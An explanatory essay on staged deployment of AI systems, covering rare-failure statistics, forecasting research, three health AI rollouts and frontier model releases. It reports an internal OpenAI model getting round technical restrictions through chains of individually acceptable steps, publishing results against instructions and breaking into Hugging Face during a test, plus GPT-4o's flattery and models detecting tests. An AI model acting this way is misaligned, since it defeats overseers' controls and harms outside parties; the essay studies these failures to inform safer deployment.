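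This argument works for revenue, but it would be a poor guide for the chatbot, because a company can win back lost revenue but can't undo a missed stroke. Giving half the population a medical chatbot in the second phase would be reckless. LinkedIn's framework also treats long-term effects as optional. It is more useful as a warning against staying at one stage too long, since keeping the fifty volunteers on the first stage for another three months will not show whether the chatbot improves anyone's health.

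Some companies have automated the decision. *An Intelligent, End-To-End Analytics Service for Safe Deployment in Large-Scale Cloud Infrastructure* describes Gandalf, a Microsoft system that monitors the Azure cloud for faults, identifies which of many simultaneous rollouts probably caused them, and determines whether that rollout should stop. Meta's system, described in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), compares users who have the change with users who don't, and applies different checks at different phases. Engineers can see how often each check's alarms were right and how many real faults it caught. Hospitals would benefit from keeping such a record for their own alarms.

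These systems work well for crashes, which computers can count. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) points out that automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which companies often lack for AI models. For example, a chatbot that wrongly tells a stroke patient to lie down produces no error message, and the patient might even rate the conversation five stars.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

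If 30,000 uses without a failure can only rule out failure rates of 1 in 10,000 or higher, a developer whose model will answer billions of questions can't learn about its rarest failures by waiting for them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure's rate from tests in which it never occurs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might comply once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance of compliance the question's *elicitation probability*. Two questions that the model refused in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, so a test in which the model refuses every request still contains information about risk.

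The researchers estimate the elicitation probability of every question in a small test set, then convert each of the ten highest probabilities, p, to the score −ln(−ln p). They plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such questions are in the set, fit a straight line, and extend it to far larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. Asking ten times as many questions has halved the number of zeros, from four to two. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3. A test of the first 100 questions might easily have produced no harmful answer.

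Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with questions about how to make dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

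A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for deciding whether a system may move to the next stage. If the forecast is ten serious events in that stage, the true number could be anywhere from one to a hundred. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence because this takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers also drew the large sets of questions from the same source as the small ones, so they did not test what happens when real users ask something new.

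Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate individual probabilities of misbehavior by sampling from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting mathematically for the difference. This matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to most commercial models.

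Angell and colleagues also found that small tests can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts the bad replies in each of 20 categories. Using real conversations also makes the new model less likely to detect that it is being tested, and detecting a test could change how it behaves. When asked to tell tests from real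 use, a model identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but flagged only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a category's rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

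They also calculated what their audit could miss, using a method closely related to the rule of three. They assumed that they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. To be 95% sure of catching all of them, if there were up to ten such kinds, they needed each to occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in the sample. If one case were enough to notice, finding none in 700,000 replies would give a bound of about 0.0004%, so requiring ten cases makes the audit roughly seven times less sensitive. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would very probably go unseen.

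*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps, for use when testers can only send a model prompts and read its answers. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten long answers is extremely long, and one in ten of those never ends, the chance of an endless answer is 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate each step from a modest sample. The researchers tested 12 models for runaway length, and ten of these for repetition as well, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can help compare models but don't predict how often real users will see the problem.

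Simulations have a further gap when the system takes actions as well as talking. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The agents don't touch real accounts, and tools that would change something return invented responses. The effects of real actions therefore remain untested, and the bank still bases its deployment decisions on what happens to real customers. At present, it seems right to hold a system back when any of these methods predicts poor results, but to begin with a small first stage even when the predictions are good.

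### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that later users resemble earlier ones, that someone notices each serious event, and that nobody is looking for ways to make the system fail.

Early users are often younger, healthier or keener on technology than later ones. Suppose the chatbot harms 1% of people over 75 and nobody else. If they are 1% of users in the first three stages but 20% in the last, the harm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.2% just as the company admits 100,000 people. Under the rule of three events per stage, the expected harm is about 185 people, compared with 201 if everyone had started at once, so staging prevents almost none of the harm. The company can avoid this by recruiting enough older people early on and counting their results separately, because 300 uses without harm by people over 75 are much better evidence about their risk than 10,000 by students.

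If the company hears of only some serious events, uses with no reported harm are proportionally weaker evidence of safety. If it learns of only one serious event in ten, 300 such uses are consistent with a harm rate as high as 10%, rather than 1%. In the example with four stages, the expected harm rises from about 16 people to about 157, because the company usually reaches the last stage before it has heard of three cases in any one stage. One in ten is plausible, since an estimated 90% or more of serious drug reactions go unreported. Phoning every patient is expensive, but the company can afford it in a stage of 500, and it may improve safety more than adding another thousand users.

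The arithmetic doesn't hold when someone deliberately searches for failures. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot give dangerous advice. Thirty thousand ordinary patients will probably never type it, so the record will be clean. But a determined person can use software to try a million phrasings and then post the one that works for anyone to use. The past failure rate then no longer predicts future failures, so a clean record offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

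The company can hire its own professional attackers to look for failures before each gate, but it should keep their findings separate from the count of events among patients. As Eshra and colleagues note, a deliberate search shows where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use. For example, the attackers could find ten failures in a chatbot that has gone a month without harming any patients.

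## Three health AI tools followed from first users to wider use

Alan, a French health insurer, expanded access to its medical chatbot, Mo, from its own employees to half of its members in four months. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, spent about a year on a first version of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes, before giving a second version to half of its clinicians. Researchers tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on volunteers in the United States. All three tools use large language models, and real patients took part each time.

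### Mo

Alan insured about 700,000 people in October 2024. Its members have been able to ask a doctor medical questions by chat since 2020. In the summer of 2024, Alan added Mo, an AI tool that asks the patient questions and gives advice while a doctor supervises.

Before anyone used Mo, its developers tested possible models on more than 800 questions from the exam that assigns French medical graduates to specialties. They also took real conversations, cut each one off just before a doctor's answer, and had a doctor review Mo's reply. Finally, they ran whole conversations with simulated patients, which let them include rare emergencies.

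Employees used Mo first, then a small share of members under selected doctors, then half of members. *Conversational Medical AI* reports that each stage lasted until Mo reached "defined safety and stability milestones", but gives no figures for them. In the last stage, a doctor still had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, could hide a message and take over, and had to talk to the patient at the end. But Mo typically answered in about 12 seconds, so a patient could read a bad message and act on it before the doctor saw it.

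For three weeks in the last stage, Alan ran a randomised comparison. Patients started 1,566 conversations, and Mo passed 640 of them to humans because they concerned insurance, for example, or showed signs of mental distress. Chance decided which of the other 926 patients received an offer to start with Mo. Of the 474 who did, 340 accepted and 298 finished the conversation. Patients then rated their experience:

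| Average rating | Offered Mo | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Feeling heard (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

Only the differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant. Both were small and based on ratings from roughly 80 patients in the Mo group and 110 in the other, because most patients left no rating. Patients offered Mo were also less likely to leave a rating, so the averages may make Mo look better than it was if annoyed patients closed the app without rating it. Every patient who used Mo also heard from a doctor, so the ratings are weak evidence about Mo alone.

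The supervising doctors rated 95% of the 298 finished conversations as good or excellent and none as dangerous overall, although they flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 as poor and hid three. These results are encouraging, but the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be about 1%, given the small sample. The patients were also young, averaging 32, and the oldest to finish a conversation with Mo was 63. Nobody rated the human doctors' conversations in the same way, so the review can't show whether Mo was more or less safe than the service it joined.

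Alan funded the study, and five of its authors were employees with stock options. The study measured safety and patients' experience but not whether patients went on to get the right care, which it left to future research.

Alan kept developing Mo, which Villeronce's *Researching AI products* (updated by Alan in November 2025) calls the company's AI health assistant. By March 2026 Alan had a million members, and Trend Hunter's *Alan Launches Mo AI Health Assistant* (2026) lists mental health features among Mo's functions. The 2024 results are not evidence for those features, because Mo handed over any conversation in which it detected mental distress.

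### AI Consult's first version

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they often have no specialist to ask. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records. The button sent the notes on a visit to a language model, which returned comments.

Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases, scoring the tool's response in each from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 85 responses a 4 or 5 and 14 a 3, and could not score the remaining case because the notes lacked enough detail. They found no harmful advice, which gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further. The main problem seemed to be that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

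A larger review of the same version was less reassuring. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 uses from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The panel considered the danger major in 37 of these. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases. They accepted help much less often. Their own first notes contained a safety problem in 547 cases, and the tool's advice led them to fix it, fully or partly, in only 118. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

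Chance can't explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of responses contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 99 random responses would be only about 1 in 3,000. A more likely reason is that Penda's team gave each response one overall score, while the later panel answered a separate question about harm. Under a single score, a useful answer with one bad suggestion could still get a 4. The later panel may also have been too strict. One doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were judgement calls in which the tool had not flagged a mistake already in the notes. If only the major concerns count, an audit of 99 cases had about an 8% chance of finding none.

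The larger review also came too late to affect the decision to proceed. Penda advertised for doctors to join the panel on 30 January 2025, the same day it began giving clinicians the next version.

### Half the clinicians in each clinic

The new version read the notes at key points in a visit without the clinician having to press a button, and the clinician still made every decision. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell if it had a suggestion, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

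Penda switched the tool on for a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The rollout lasted until 18 April 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits that could be analysed in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda treated the first month as a settling-in period.

During that month, staff who sat in with clinicians found that the system responded slowly, a problem earlier tests had missed. The delay grew with the number of requests the system handled at once, and only a real rollout produced enough requests to make it noticeable. Penda's engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

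Penda also found that clinicians were ignoring the red alerts. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda could tell that the visible alerts were changing so little only because it had the silent group for comparison. It appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they ranked against the others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

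To count errors, 108 doctors reviewed notes from 5,666 sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to about one avoided for every 18 visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be chance, and Penda might well have dropped the tool if it had judged it then.

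These figures probably exaggerate the improvement in care. The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so a clinician who did the same work but described it better would appear to make fewer errors. Two doctors reviewing the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

The tool had a cost in time too. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

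Patients did not clearly fare better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this question. It also looked at whether patients went to another clinic or pharmacy, but this was a poor measure of quality. Patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere than those who got only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the pills they came for.

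Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. The clinician was in the silent group and could not see the several red alerts that AI Consult had raised. The other patient was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. AI Consult recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice. They found no case in which the advice had caused harm.

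The death in the silent group shows that hiding a tool's output can withhold useful warnings, even though it protects patients if the tool is bad. Penda could not have asked someone to check every hidden red alert, since 40% of the visits in the silent group ended with one. It could perhaps have passed on a few kinds, such as those about dangerous vital signs. This seems worth doing even though it would have made the comparison slightly less clear.

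OpenAI, which makes the model that AI Consult uses, funded the study, selected the 108 doctors and helped with the analysis. Several authors worked for Penda.

### The trial that followed

Another randomised trial of AI Consult began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. Most of the authors came from outside Penda, and six Kenyan family doctors judged the outcomes.

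The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no reliable effect.

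The group with the tool had slightly more treatment failures but came out ahead after adjustment. The adjustment probably matters so much because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the clinic that enrolled the most patients, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, described "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Few readers would guess from this that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

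The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. This was very optimistic, because clinicians may ignore the tool's advice and most patients recover anyway. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

During the earlier rollout, Penda recorded about 500 eligible visits a day from patients who had agreed to the use of their data. At that rate, it would reach 139,000 visits in about nine months. The main expense is following patients up, since research assistants phoned each one on days 3 and 14. If PATH takes the tool to more clinics, it could run the expansion as a stepped-wedge trial, randomizing the order in which clinics start and comparing outcomes the clinics already record, such as return visits.

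The trial did confirm that clinicians kept better notes. Among 2,000 visits that the family doctors reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often in both groups. The family doctors also checked 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice in 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Six patients died during the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

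Mateen is now working to bring AI Consult to health systems elsewhere. Expansion seems defensible because the tool costs four cents per patient and has shown no sign of causing serious harm, as long as nobody advertises it as making patients healthier. But Penda has good computers, regular audits and well-supplied clinics. A rural hospital with a poor internet connection would need its own small pilot, because the slow responses that Penda fixed in a month might be permanent there.

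### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot run by the Dartmouth College researchers who built it. They used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults across the United States who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to chat for four weeks, and could keep using it without prompts for four more.

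On average, people sent the chatbot 260 messages and spent just over six hours with it in the first four weeks. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies have rated their bond with a therapist.

The researchers measured depression with a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, gives these average changes:

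| Change in depression score since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

A fall of five points or more is usually considered meaningful for a patient, and the Therabot group passed that mark. But people on the waiting list also improved, so only about 3.5 points of the change at four weeks can be credited to Therabot. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which researchers conventionally call large. For worries about weight, the gap at eight weeks was 0.63 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 1.18, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large.

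Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them. They intervened 28 times for 106 users, 15 times over safety concerns, including when users expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At the same rate, 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions in eight weeks, and staff would have to read millions of messages to find them. The trial did not test releasing Therabot without this staff review.

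A waiting list is also a weak comparison. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who get a chatbot expect to feel better, while people told to wait may be disappointed. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something attentive to talk to every day. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that compare Therabot with an active treatment and with the same amount of time with a human therapist. About 27% of the participants were already receiving other treatment, and The Mental Elf criticises the researchers for saying little about this. It also notes that the volunteers were well educated and probably open to AI.

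Eight weeks is too short to find out whether people relapse or come to depend on the chatbot. The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. If none of the 106 users had suffered a particular serious harm, its true rate could still have been almost 3%. That uncertainty is far too great to justify unsupervised use by a group that includes people with suicidal thoughts.

### Which questions widened, and who could have said no

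| | Mo | AI Consult | Therabot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the criteria widened | From safety and stability to patients' experience | From safe advice to clinicians' errors, then to treatment failure | They started broad, with symptoms and safety in one trial |
| What stayed narrow | No health outcomes; few older patients | One network of city clinics; 14 days of follow-up | Eight weeks; no comparison with another treatment |
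| Who evaluated it | Alan's staff and doctors | Penda, then Penda with OpenAI, then mostly outside researchers | The university team that built it |

The criteria for evaluating AI Consult widened the most, and its results became less impressive as they did. Every clinician who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved the quality of care, but this was the weakest evidence. Reviewers of the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors, and neither study detected a benefit to patients.

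Therabot's trial, by contrast, measured symptoms directly. This was possible because depression changes enough in a month for a trial of 210 people to detect a difference. Most patients at a general clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a similar trial of AI Consult needs many thousands. Mo's developers could have measured something easier than health outcomes. They already had two randomised groups, and could have phoned patients a week later to find out how many in each group had followed the advice or gone to an emergency department.

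With all three tools, people could intervene in individual cases. Alan's doctors could stop Mo in the middle of a conversation, Penda's clinicians could overrule an alert, and Therabot's staff could contact a user. These powers are not a gate on wider release, because a doctor who hides one bad message has no say in whether another 100,000 people get the chatbot next month.

Alan may have required its tool to meet the milestones before expanding its use, but outsiders can't judge how demanding they were without the figures. In its account of the 100-case audit, Penda didn't say how many harmful responses would have led it to hold the tool back. The later trial of AI Consult had the clearest outside check, an independent safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. But a lack of benefit could not have ended the trial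 early, because Agweyu and colleagues set no stopping rules for efficacy. Their reason was that the tool only advised clinicians. Ethics committees and county authorities had to approve the research. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided AI Consult fell outside its remit.

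## How frontier AI companies stage the release of their models

A company that releases a frontier model has to plan its stages around misuse as well as accidents, because it has to expect that some users will want help with fraud or computer break-ins. Penda's clinicians had no reason to misuse AI Consult. OpenAI and Anthropic both give some new models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The idea of holding a model back dates to 2019, when it was applied to a model that could do little more than continue a piece of text.

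### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained in four sizes. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it learns during training. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first and released the others over the next nine months.

| Date | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
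| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse in bulk. The delay gave the company time to look for such misuse and other researchers time to work on defences. Its staff watched public forums for people planning to use the model for propaganda, and it gave some outside groups the larger versions early. When Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text, the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest version to 6.91 for the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published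 the largest version.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Others objected that withholding the model kept university researchers from checking the results but wouldn't stop a government from training its own copy. Two computer scientists from Brown University gave the second group evidence in August 2019, when they published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that training it cost about $50,000.

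OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger model each time. Anyone could download each version on the day it appeared, and OpenAI could not take it back. OpenAI was therefore using a weaker version to predict what people would do with a stronger one. The evaluation criteria widened from what the model could write to whether readers believed its text and whether software could detect it. The search for misuse was the weakest part, because a competent propagandist has no need to discuss plans on a public forum.

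### The case for repeated releases

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. From June 2020 people could apply to use it over the internet, and the company could monitor their use and cut off anyone who abused it. OpenAI later adopted a general policy of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learning from how people use each one.

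Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adapt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company has to combine tests before release with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.

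The argument about testing is hard to dispute, since the kidney model in Toronto failed on its first new patients for a reason that no test on the old images could have revealed. But it supports starting small more than releasing soon, because a company could learn much of the same from a longer stage with few users. The argument about adapting holds only if the gaps between releases are long enough for people to adapt. If a school takes a year to write its rules on chatbots, its pupils may have moved on to models that the rules don't mention.

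Iterative deployment also relies on somebody noticing faults. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, which users had been complaining about in public. Users would be much slower to notice a model that made them slightly worse at their jobs.

### Employees as the first users

A company's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work on one problem by itself for a very long time and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company let some employees use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had typically stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. Many of its controls also checked actions one at a time, but the model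 could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

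This is roughly how a gate should work. Evidence from a small group led OpenAI to restrict use, add to its evaluation criteria and test the repair before expanding use again. The replay was a fairly easy test, though, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to those same failures. The Toronto team faced the same problem after repairing its kidney model, so it tested the model on new patients. The weeks of renewed use provide some new evidence. But "no serious circumvention" would be stronger evidence after 30,000 long sessions than after 300, and OpenAI doesn't report how many there were.

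The internal stage also affected outsiders. In one case the model published its results on a public site despite instructions to share them only inside the company, and other people built on them before OpenAI took them down. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a system acts by itself, exposure depends on what it can reach as well as how many people use it, so a stage with twenty employees and open internet access may be riskier than one with a thousand customers and no internet access.

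Both companies have also begun to check models before employees can use them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a 24-hour review before staff in general could use an early version. This was Anthropic's first such review, and it was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. But early versions later took a few actions that Anthropic considered problematic, and the company found faults in its own safety processes only after staff had started using the model. A day is a short time to examine a system whose failures may appear only in long tasks. OpenAI now also requires a model like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before employees can use it.

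### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, and it turned out to be exceptionally good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker could use. It could also write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of those flaws. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other organisations that would use the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

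Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain why Anthropic gave defenders access first. They compare the model with *fuzzers*, programs that feed random data into software until it crashes. When fuzzers were new, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now an essential tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, because developers can find and repair flaws before releasing their software. In the short run attackers could gain more, because there is a lot of old software that nobody has checked with such a model. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. A limited release gives defenders a head start before models of similar ability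 become widely available.

The system card states that Anthropic's decision to restrict the model did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a danger that those rules had not covered. But because the rules did not require the restriction, outsiders could not have predicted it from them, or used them to hold Anthropic to account if it had released the model to everyone.

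As with GPT-2, some people suspected a publicity campaign, and Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the two cases differ in an important way, because OpenAI held GPT-2 back out of general caution about a new kind of system, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in every major operating system and browser. Outside evidence supports this view. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

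### What the partners' work revealed

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in these projects that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

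Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patched out of 1,596 reported by the same date, apparently including flaws of every severity. These figures make the maintainers look a little slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent and some repairs happen without an announcement. But many maintainers are volunteers, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

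The evaluation criteria therefore widened during this stage. Before the release, Anthropic had measured what the model could find. Once partners were using it, the company could also see how many of its findings were real and how fast the rest of the software world could respond. The slow patching is an effect on a wider system, in Weidinger and colleagues' sense, and no test of the model alone would have measured it. The project aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but the figures don't yet show whether it has.

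The next step mostly widened access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to add them, but it is not evidence that the first 50 partners had used the model safely.

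Anthropic said general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model's cyber abilities, and that as far as it knew no developer had them. On 6 October 2026 it launched an expanded programme with three tiers of access, in which security professionals can apply for the level that suits their work. The programme turns access that began as an emergency measure for one model into a permanent arrangement for the company's most capable models, including the later Mythos 5.1. Participants meet fewer automatic blocks than ordinary users. The partners of Project Glasswing move into one of the tiers.

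*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* treats how capable a system may become and who may have access to it as separate decisions. Anthropic's tiers address only access. That may be enough for a model the company can keep on its own computers, as long as people outside the tiers can't get access to it.

### The leak on the first day

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people outside the limited release had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. They were members of a private online chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's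 systems.

Tech Brew (2026) questioned whether a limited rollout works as a safeguard if this can happen. David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen because the 40 or so companies probably gave access to thousands of people. With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person poses little risk. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on access, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and over 99% with 5,000.

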